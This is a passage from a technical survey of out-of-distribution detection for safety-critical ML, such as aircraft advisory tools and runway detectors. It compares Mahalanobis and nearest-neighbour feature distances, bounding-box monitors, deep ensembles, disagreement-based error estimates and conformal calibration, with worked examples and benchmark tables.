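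Someone who equates the domain with the data would accept this result, since nobody has evidence that the tool works in states without nearby data. An operator would object that the tool rejects a third or more of the conditions it was meant to serve. The recordings alone don't settle this disagreement, because they show where aircraft flew but not where the system's advice would have been correct.

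A second experiment tested whether the method can keep a dangerous region out of the envelope. The researchers removed all states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining data wrongly admitted 55% of new points from that region. The kernels admitted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers supplied 62,192 OOD samples from the region.

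This is a large improvement on the hull, but a written rule using the two limits that define the region would exclude all of it without any samples. Where people can state what is dangerous, a written rule is simpler and stricter. Christensen and colleagues similarly describe their OOD samples as a complement to exclusions that experts specify. They also warn that unsafe conditions in the recorded data remain inside the derived ODD.

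Using fewer anchors can reduce the computation with little loss of accuracy. The basic method compares every new state with every anchor, and each aviation experiment took about 11 to 14 hours. But two random subsets of 5,000 anchors matched the known vertical ODD almost exactly as well as the full set did.

### Distance in a network's feature space

The chemists' methods and the kernel-based ODD both work with parameters that people have chosen. A region defined by altitude, speed and path angle would include the wet runway, as the written cone does, because glare changes none of those numbers. A detector can respond to a condition that nobody listed only if its features come from the image itself. Engineers can estimate a density over whole images with a deep generative model, though researchers dispute what such densities mean. They can instead measure distances in the learned features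 of the network that already does the task.

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced a widely used method of this kind in 2018. It replaces the chemists' single centre with one centre per class, which suits a classifier because training tends to group the features of each class together. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, set out the calculation:

1. Run all the training images through the network and record the features *z* of each one, usually from the last layer before the output.
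2. Average the features of each class *c* to get its mean μ_c.
3. Subtract the class mean from the features of each image, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It describes how features spread around their class means, and every class shares it.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, and use the smallest as the detector score:

*d*² = min over *c* of (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c).

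Suppose one class has its mean at (0, 0), and its two features vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The point (15, 0) is 15 units from the mean by Euclidean distance, and (0, 5) is 5 units away. The Mahalanobis distance here divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the first point is 15/10 = 1.5 units away and the second is farther, at 5/1 = 5 units. Many training examples lie as far out as the first point by this measure, but almost none lie as far out as the second.

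The same division can amplify noise in features that barely vary across the training images. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, a meaningless change of 0.05 adds 5 units to the distance. This is a particular concern when engineers apply a large general-purpose image model to a narrow task that uses few of its features. Bolluyt and Comaniciu therefore keep only the highest-variance directions that together account for 95% or 99% of the total variance. With three pretrained models and four datasets, their method beat both plain Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 average results.

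Dropping low-variance directions leaves the method unable to detect a fault that shows up only in those directions. The example above shows this in exaggerated form. The first feature has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so the first accounts for 99.01% of the total. The method would discard the second feature and give the point (0, 5) a distance of zero. Real networks have hundreds of features, so losing one will usually matter less.

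Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects a different weakness. Some features vary for reasons that have little to do with class, such as the overall contrast of a photograph. The method fits one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and subtracts the distance to it:

relative distance = min over *c* of (*d*_c² − *d*₀²).

Suppose one image has a squared distance of 30 to its nearest class and 28 to the training data as a whole, while another has distances of 26 and 14. Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the first image as less familiar. The relative version subtracts the distance to the whole training data from the distance to the nearest class, which gives scores of 2 and 12. It ranks the second image as less familiar because that image is unusual mainly in the features that separate the classes.

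*Mahalanobis++* (2025) divides each feature vector by its length before fitting anything, so that (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Some networks produce feature vectors of very different lengths, which fits poorly with the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. The extra computation is negligible. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that such scaling makes a detector less sensitive to inputs that differ from the training data mainly in magnitude.

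### Nearest neighbours and boxes in feature space

All the Mahalanobis methods treat each class as a single cluster shaped like a stretched ball. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that this assumption may not hold in deep networks. A class of lorries might form one cluster for side views and another for front views, with its mean in the empty space between them. Chemists have the same problem with leverage, but here it occurs within a single class.

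In 2022 Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed using nearest-neighbour distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Their detector scales all feature vectors to length 1 and stores those of the training images. For a new input, it uses the distance to the *k*-th nearest stored vector as the score. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the clusters of feature vectors, but it needs the stored vectors for as long as the detector is in use.

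A nearest-neighbour detector can need far more storage than a Mahalanobis detector. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a standard ResNet-18 network computes 512 features for each image. A Mahalanobis detector stores ten means and one 512 × 512 matrix, about 267,000 numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector that keeps the features of every image stores 25.6 million, roughly a hundred times as many. For ImageNet-1K, with about 1.28 million images and 2,048 features per image from a larger ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector stores 6.2 million numbers and the nearest-neighbour detector 2.6 billion. Engineers can keep only a sample of the images or use an index to speed up the search, but they must maintain the index whenever the reference data change.

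Yahiaoui and colleagues return to the bounding box, but use many small boxes instead of one large one. They divide the training images in each class into clusters, about 70 per class for CIFAR-10, and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature within each cluster. The small boxes enclose much less empty space than a single large box would. The monitored features include the values in the last layer before the output and summaries of earlier layers, such as the share of image positions where a feature is active.

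An older version of the method only checked whether an input fell inside a box. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead count how many features fall outside a box's limits. The detector score is the count for the best-matching box. When the network is unsure of the class, they average the scores for all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. An engineer can read off which limits an input violated, although a limit on an internal feature is much harder to interpret than one on altitude.

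### Benchmark standings in 2026

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared these detectors under the OpenOOD protocol, which tests them on the same pretrained networks. The near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 contain photographs of other kinds of object, and the far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD inputs first, then far-OOD inputs. It also includes two methods that don't measure distance, for comparison. The first uses the network's highest class probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. The second, SCALE, rescales the network's internal activations before computing a score from its outputs.

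| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 0.907 / 0.945 | 0.800 / 0.887 | 0.786 / 0.951 |
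| SCALE | 0.848 / 0.864 | 0.810 / 0.814 | 0.814 / 0.965 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance performs worse than the highest class probability in every column, and on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K it is barely better than guessing. The relative version closes most of the gap, which suggests that variation shared by all classes was a large part of the problem. The boxes perform best on CIFAR-10 and on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, though these are their developers' own results. SCALE, which doesn't measure distance to the training data, performs best on ImageNet-1K.

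Near-OOD detection remains weak at the thresholds people would have to use. On near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K, Yahiaoui and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 65% for relative Mahalanobis distance, 71% for nearest neighbours and 60% even for SCALE. These error rates are high whether the measure treats in-distribution or OOD inputs as the positives.

The ranking of methods also depends on the network. The results above all come from convolutional networks. With ViT-B/16, a transformer trained for the same ImageNet-1K task, the near-OOD AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance rises from 0.554 to 0.790, compared with 0.735 for the highest class probability, 0.741 for nearest neighbours and 0.823 for the averaged boxes. Plain Mahalanobis distance therefore beats nearest neighbours on this network, the reverse of their order in the earlier table. Yahiaoui and colleagues observe that no method has yet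 beaten the others on every dataset and architecture.

The choice of layers also affects which inputs the boxes detect. For CIFAR-100, boxes built from the last layer before the output alone had an AUROC of 0.796 for near-OOD inputs and 0.835 for far-OOD inputs. Adding features from the last four convolutional layers of each block lowered the near-OOD figure to 0.762 and raised the far-OOD figure to 0.899. Earlier layers respond more to edges, colours and textures, which differ sharply in the far-OOD sets but help little in detecting a new kind of object photographed in the same style. A runway detector needs protection from fog and glare more than from new kinds of object, so its monitor may work better with the earlier layers, although none of these test sets shows familiar objects in fog.

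## The case for ensembles: disagreement between models

Ensemble methods avoid the choice of features that density and distance methods depend on. Engineers train several models separately and run each new input through all of them. Training tends to make the models give similar answers near the training examples, but their answers can differ elsewhere. On this argument, disagreement between the models indicates where inputs stop resembling the training data, so engineers do not need to estimate a density.

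An ensemble can reveal an unfamiliar input only if its members extrapolate differently. The straight line fitted to *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1 gave 2.83 at *x* = 3, where the right answer is 9. Suppose a second model has learned the curve exactly. The two models nearly agree between 0 and 1 but differ widely at *x* = 3, so a user with both can see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. But if both models were straight lines fitted to different samples of the same data, both would give about 2.83, and the user would trust a bad prediction.

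### How to train a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a short recipe for neural networks:

1. Use a network that outputs probabilities, and train it with a proper scoring rule, a measure that is best on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The usual loss for classifiers already qualifies.
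2. Train five copies on the whole training set, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order.
3. For a new input, average the five sets of probabilities.

They also suggest training on slightly altered, adversarial copies of the examples, but this helped only on some datasets.

Older ensembles, such as random forests, often give each member a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on resamples made their networks worse. Random starting weights are enough to make neural networks differ because training can end in many different solutions.

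The runway detector predicts coordinates instead of classes. Each network in an ensemble would then predict a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and the combined variance is

(average of the members' variances) + (variance of the members' means).

Suppose two networks place the left edge of the runway at pixels 100 and 140, each with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The combined variance is 25 + 400 = 425, and the 400 comes from the disagreement between the networks. The combined standard deviation is about 21 pixels.

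Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. As they added networks, the averaged predictions for letters became less confident much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less compute and runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An ensemble can therefore miss an input from an unknown class if it resembles a known one.

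### Ambiguity and disagreement

An ensemble can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because its members disagree. Entropy separates the two. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and for two classes it runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. For *M* members with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_M and average *p̄*,

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) × (sum of the members' entropies H(*p*ₘ)) + *I*.

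The last term, *I*, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Researchers often treat the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and *I* as epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

| Two members' probabilities | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
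|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | 1 bit | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | 0.29 bits | 0.29 | 0 |

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the contradictory pair to doctors who give opposite diagnoses, and the evenly split pair to doctors who all say they can't make one. A detector that uses total entropy would treat both pairs alike, although an evenly split pair may just mean a familiar image is blurred. A detector that uses *I* would flag only the contradictory pair. Neither detector would flag the confident pair in the last row, even if the input came from an unknown class and both members were wrong.

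The amount of disagreement also depends on how engineers train the members. Heiss and colleagues list resampling, learning rate and several other settings that affect it, and note that developers usually choose them without considering disagreement. Two teams could therefore draw different boundaries from the same data.

Their remedy rescales ambiguity and disagreement separately, using two constants fitted on held-out data. One constant moves each member's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives a class) towards or away from the ensemble's mean. This mostly affects inputs on which the members already disagree. For example, if the constant doubles every distance from the mean, two members with log-odds of 2 and 4 move to 1 and 5, and their average probability falls from 0.93 to 0.86. Two members at 2.9 and 3.1 move to 2.8 and 3.2, and their average probability stays at 0.95.

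On text classification, this rescaling reduced the negative log-likelihood, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities, by up to 15%. Five rescaled members could do better than 50 members with only an overall confidence adjustment. Heiss and colleagues call their paper a preliminary version. A constant fitted on familiar inputs may also be unsuitable for unfamiliar ones, where the disagreement matters most.

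### Tests on corrupted images

Much of the reputation of ensembles comes from a 2019 comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them under 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five intensities each. These corruptions are covariate shifts, so they are closer than new kinds of object are to the conditions that a landing envelope excludes.

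The table gives the median result over the corrupted test sets. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so a network that is right 60% of the time when it is 80% confident has a gap of 0.20. Lower is better for both. Temperature scaling adjusts a single network's confidence using held-out clean data.

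| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, calibration | ImageNet, Brier | ImageNet, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

The ensemble's advantage in calibration was larger under heavier corruption. At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for a single network. But every method got worse as the corruption increased. An ensemble of ten also needs ten times the computation and storage of one network, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit.

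Ensembles did less well on new classes. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling gave higher entropy than the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, but more than a third of its answers with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

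### Whether one larger network does as well

These results show that ensembles give better probabilities than their members alone, but they don't show that disagreement is the reason. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether it is, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, which can also be separated exactly from the members' average uncertainty.

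As expected, the ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary test images. But when Abe and colleagues compared only images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the extra disagreement almost disappeared. The remaining differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

This is a serious problem for disagreement as an OOD score. If the match were exact, disagreement would add no information about whether an image was shifted beyond what the members' average uncertainty already provided. A familiar image that left each network as unsure as a shifted one would produce just as much disagreement.

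Abe and colleagues also matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 were mostly on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy corruption. The two findings are compatible because Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary data. They acknowledge that training such a network isn't always straightforward, so someone with a good network and spare computing power may still find it easier to train four more copies.

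All their shifted datasets keep the original classes, so they don't show whether disagreement would help detect a new kind of object. Their evidence is directly relevant to fog or blur over a runway, however, and it suggests that engineers should compare an ensemble of five networks with a strong single network before adopting the ensemble.

### Estimating error without labels

Disagreement can also be used to estimate how often a model is wrong, which an OOD score doesn't measure directly. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds. On unlabelled test images, the networks' error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the rate at which the pair disagreed, so a pair that disagreed on 10% of images would usually have an error rate of 10% to 13%.

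This is surprising because two networks with an error rate of 10% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of images. Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected rates are equal if the ensemble is calibrated. Suppose that for a certain group of images, 80% of training runs answer A and 20% answer B. Two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability

1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32.

If the ensemble is calibrated, A is right for 80% of these images and B for 20%. A random run is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as the disagreement. If A is right for only 60% of the images and B for 40%, the error rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, but the disagreement stays at 0.32.

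Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that deep ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on in-distribution data. They object that the estimate therefore becomes less reliable when people most need it. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of the note.

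Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement rate depends only on the averaged probabilities. The contradictory pair and the evenly split pair in the entropy table both average (0.5, 0.5), so each gives a rate of 0.5. The rate therefore measures total uncertainty and can't show whether an input is unfamiliar or merely ambiguous.

Disagreement between models can sometimes still estimate their error when the test data differs from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when moving from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. An operator would not know in advance whether a new condition was one of the exceptions.

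In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) aim for a cautious upper bound on a classifier's error instead of an accurate estimate. They found that earlier estimators usually overestimated a classifier's accuracy, and by more as its true accuracy fell. Their method trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic can't disagree much, the original is probably still accurate on the new data.

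The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on new data minus the rate on familiar data. If the true labels would produce no larger a discrepancy than the critic does, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

new error ≤ familiar error + discrepancy + √[(*n*_S + 4*n*_T) ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*_S*n*_T)],

where *n*_S and *n*_T are the numbers of familiar and new inputs. Suppose a classifier has an error of 5% on 5,000 familiar images, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of these and on 28% of 5,000 new images. The discrepancy is 25 percentage points. At *δ* = 0.01 the last term adds 4.8 points, so the new error is at most about 35%.

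Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held "effectively 100% of the time" in their tests, including accuracy drops as large as 70%. The few failures involved one type of learned representation. They admit that, apart from sampling error, the assumption about the critic is equivalent to the bound itself, so users can't confirm it for a new shift without labels. The critics are linear functions of the original network's features or outputs. If glare leaves those features unchanged, no such critic can single out the wet runways.

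Both methods need a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. They could help an airline decide whether to keep using a runway detector at a new airport, but they can't help a pilot decide whether to trust the detector's output on a single new image.

### Whether disagreement fades as data grow

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is correct given limited data. It shrinks as developers collect more in-distribution data, because fewer models remain plausible, and with unlimited data it disappears. OOD inputs would still exist, but a detector based on epistemic uncertainty would flag none of them. Li and colleagues conclude that such a detector measures something other than whether an input is OOD.

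They illustrate this with an experiment on three classes (aeroplane, dog and truck). They trained only a final linear layer, using fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They represented uncertainty about that layer with a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the best-fitting weights. As they added training data, this distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it approached the performance of a single model.

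The objection applies fully to models whose predictions are determined everywhere by familiar data. Three exact points determine a quadratic curve, so an ensemble of quadratics fitted to *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1 would agree exactly at *x* = 3, even if the true relationship changed at *x* = 2 and all of them were wrong.

A large, flexible neural network, by contrast, may be able to represent two functions that match between 0 and 1 but differ beyond that range. Even unlimited data between 0 and 1 can't distinguish them, so training from different starting weights can produce different functions. Li and colleagues' linear layer allows much less of this variation because its features are fixed. Their experiment shows that the effect occurs in that kind of model, but it doesn't test separately trained networks.

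Indirect evidence suggests that ensemble members still disagree after training on large datasets. Abe and colleagues show that an ensemble's improvement in Brier score over its average member exactly equals the variance of the members' probabilities. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, with 1.28 million training images, five networks improved the score from 0.317 to 0.280, so the variance was about 0.037 on ordinary test images, compared with 0.405 for the contradictory pair in the entropy table. The median scores from Ovadia and colleagues suggest a larger variance on corrupted images, about 0.066, though with ten members and a different network.

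These datasets have a fixed size, so the figures don't show whether detection gets worse as developers add data. Testing this directly would require training full ensembles on increasing amounts of data and measuring their AUROC on the same OOD inputs each time. For now, the objection refutes the general claim that epistemic uncertainty identifies OOD inputs, but not the narrower claim that five separately trained networks can detect some of them.

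Shared mistakes are probably a greater danger for a runway detector. Five networks trained on the same dry runways might all place the rectangle around the same patch of glare, and training them on more images of dry runways would not necessarily make them disagree. Engineers could try to make the members more varied, but when Abe and colleagues combined networks with different architectures and similar accuracy, the ensembles were no more accurate on shifted images than expected from their performance on ordinary images.

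## The case for conformal calibration: a bounded false-alarm rate

An engineer who picks the threshold for a density, distance or ensemble score by eye doesn't know how often the detector will flag familiar inputs in use. Conformal calibration, which Christensen and colleagues used for their kernel-based ODD, sets the threshold from the scores of familiar inputs not used in training. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a level chosen in advance, whatever the score measures and however it is distributed.

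### From ranks to a p-value

Suppose there are *n* calibration scores, and a new input has the score *s*. Its conformal p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *s*) / (*n* + 1).

The detector flags the input if *p* is at most a chosen level *α*, such as 5%.

The proof relies on exchangeability. If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. If it is the *k*-th highest, then *k* − 1 calibration scores are above it and *p* = *k*/(*n* + 1). The chance that *p* is at most *α* is therefore the share of ranks with *k* ≤ *α*(*n* + 1), which can't exceed *α*. With 99 calibration scores and a 5% level, for example, the detector flags a new input if its score is among the five highest of the 100. Ties can only make *p* larger, so the bound still holds.

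The 1 in the numerator counts the new input, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), and the detector needs at least 19 calibration inputs to flag anything at the 5% level. Without the 1, an input that scored above the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, and the detector would flag it no matter how strict the level.

Engineers also have to finalize the scoring function before they calibrate it. If they tuned it on the calibration images, those images would tend to score as more familiar than new ones, and the detector would raise too many false alarms. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that several detectors in PyOD, a widely used software library, can't support the guarantee because their scoring functions don't stay fixed after training.

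### The rate for the calibration set in hand

The 5% bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. In practice they collect one and may use it for years. If its highest scores happen to be low, the threshold will be low too, and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as they use that set.

The size of this effect follows from the mathematics of ranks if the calibration inputs are independent and the scores continuous. With *n* = 1,000 and a 5% level, the threshold is the 50th highest calibration score. The realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The rate is above 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets and above 6% for about 8% of them.

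Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested whether false-alarm rates follow the predicted Beta distribution, using about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured the realised false-alarm rate for each set at a 10% level. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

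Strict levels need far more data, because the spread relative to the level shrinks only with the square root of *nα*. In the earlier example with 10 OOD inputs among 10,000, the false-alarm rate had to fall to about 0.09% before half of the alarms were real. A conformal test needs at least 1,111 calibration inputs to reach that level, and about 56,000 to match the relative precision that 1,000 inputs give at 5%.

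Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, offer a stronger guarantee for engineers who have only one calibration set. They replace each p-value with a larger one. With probability 1 − *δ* over the draw of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is then at most the chosen significance level, simultaneously for all levels. With 1,000 calibration inputs and *δ* = 0.1, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. At the 5% level, this version flags only inputs whose original p-value is at most about 3.3%.

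Engineers who choose a single level in advance can use a smaller correction. By the Beta law, moving the threshold from the 50th to the 41st highest calibration score keeps the realised false-alarm rate below 5% for about nine in ten calibration sets. The larger correction is useful when they want to choose the level after seeing the results.

### The cost in missed inputs

Higher p-values mean fewer alarms, so a detector with the stricter guarantee also misses more OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues measured this loss on batches of inputs while controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target rate of *α*. It sorts the p-values of *m* inputs, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *kα*/*m*, and flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values.

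This target is closer to what an operator cares about than a fixed 5% level, because it accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. It can also require very small p-values. For a single OOD input among 10,000 to be flagged at a 20% target, its p-value must be at most 0.00002, which requires at least 49,999 calibration inputs.

The table shows results for an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, at a 20% target. One tenth of the inputs in each test set were outliers. The last two columns give the share of alarms that were false at the 90th percentile of calibration sets, so one set in ten had a higher share.

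| Dataset | Outliers caught, plain | Outliers caught, stricter | False share, plain | False share, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| KDDCup99 | 75.4% | 68.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

The correction removed almost no detections on the Shuttle data, where the score separated outliers well, but it removed more than three quarters of them on Digits. In 2026 Hennhöfer and colleagues compared three versions of the correction on the Shuttle data, using a method that trains and calibrates on the same inputs. They too found that the correction reduced the false share for unlucky calibration sets but caught fewer anomalies.

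Novello and colleagues used the same idea to recompute published benchmark results. An AUROC is estimated from a finite test set, so the false-alarm rates on its curve may be too low by chance. The researchers replaced each rate with an upper bound that holds with 99% probability. On the OpenOOD benchmark, the AUROC usually fell by one to two percentage points. For the nearest-neighbours method on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.907 to 0.897.

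The drop was similar for most detectors, so their order changed little. But Novello and colleagues note that new methods on such benchmarks often lead by only a fraction of a point, which is less than the correction. The corrections were larger and varied more on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets that often have much smaller test sets. The corrected AUROC is only partly conservative, because the detection rates on the curve are still uncorrected estimates from the OOD test images.

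### False alarms for particular kinds of input

The guarantee is also an average over familiar inputs, so some kinds of input may get far more false alarms than others. Suppose 90% of a runway detector's images show a distant runway and 10% a close one. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% on distant runways and 36.5% on close ones averages 5%, so the overall bound would hold even though most of the false alarms would come just before touchdown.

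*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) reports differences of this size in a network that draws boxes around objects. The paper groups the boxes by size and by whether they touch the edge of the image, then compares each new box only with familiar boxes from its group. The table shows the results at a 5% level on BDD100K, a set of driving images, and PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The AUROC is an average over two OOD datasets.

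| Calibration boxes | False alarms by group, BDD100K | AUROC, BDD100K | False alarms by group, PASCAL-VOC | AUROC, PASCAL-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.0–36.6% | 0.944 | 0.05–20.1% | 0.742 |
| Grouped by size | 3.4–36.2% | 0.962 | 2.5–6.3% | 0.918 |
| Grouped by size and edge contact | 2.6–5.3% | 0.959 | 0.8–7.4% | 0.918 |

Grouping by size alone was not enough for the driving images, where one group still had a false-alarm rate of 36.2%.

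Grouping also improved detection, although it leaves the order of boxes within each group unchanged. Lee and colleagues explain this with an example in which familiar small boxes have an average score of 10, familiar large boxes have an average of 0, and OOD boxes of either size score 2 higher. With a single threshold, a familiar small box looks more suspicious than an OOD large one, and the AUROC is 0.71. Comparing each box only with boxes of its own size raises the AUROC to 0.92.

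Each group needs its own calibration data, however. If engineers divide 1,000 inputs evenly among eight groups, each group has 125, and the standard deviation of the realised false-alarm rate at a 5% level grows from 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Engineers also have to name the groups in advance, so they can include a group for wet runways only if somebody has thought of that condition.

### What the bound leaves open

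The bound applies only to familiar inputs. If an engineer gave every image a random number as its score, conformal calibration would still keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the detector would catch only 5% of OOD images.

Some scores do worse than random numbers. Suppose the score is the number of edges in an image, on the theory that cluttered images are unusual. Fog blurs edges, so a foggy runway would score lower than almost every calibration image and its p-value would be close to 1. The detector would never flag fog, and its false-alarm rate would still be within the bound.

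Published detectors can also rank OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution images, and some generative models rank them as more familiar than their training data. In the results that Novello and colleagues recomputed, the detector RankFeat had an AUROC of 0.39 on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200, so it usually misranked them in this way. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a conformal test with this score at the 5% level would catch about 2% of the OOD inputs.

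Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the OOD inputs that may arrive. They instead combine several scores so that detection depends less on any one. Adding the scores together can miss an OOD input that raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, because the sum stays the same.

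Their method computes a conformal p-value for each of *K* scores and sorts them. It flags the input if, for any *i* from 1 to *K*, the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most

*iα* / (*K* × *C*), where *C* = (1 + *ε*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*).

The sum of fractions allows for any dependence between the scores, which all come from the same image. The margin *ε* makes the bound hold for the particular calibration set used, with a chosen probability, if that set is large enough. With five scores, *α* = 10% and *ε* = 1, the detector flags an input if its smallest p-value is at most 0.44%, or if all five are at most 2.2%. The limits for two, three and four scores fall between these.

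Magesh and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10. They combined eleven scores: Mahalanobis distances from five layers, five scores based on correlations between features, and one "energy" score computed from the network's outputs. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in each of four OOD datasets. The energy score alone detected 73.2% to 81.2%, and the Mahalanobis distance from the last layer before the output detected 82.8% to 91.0%. With a second network, the energy score's detection rate ranged from 42.4% to 96.9% across datasets, while the combination's stayed between 94.6% and 97.8%.

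Combining the scores protects against choosing the wrong one, but it can't help if they all miss the same condition. The four OOD datasets contained house numbers and photographs of other scenes and objects, so these results don't show how well the combined scores would detect fog or glare.

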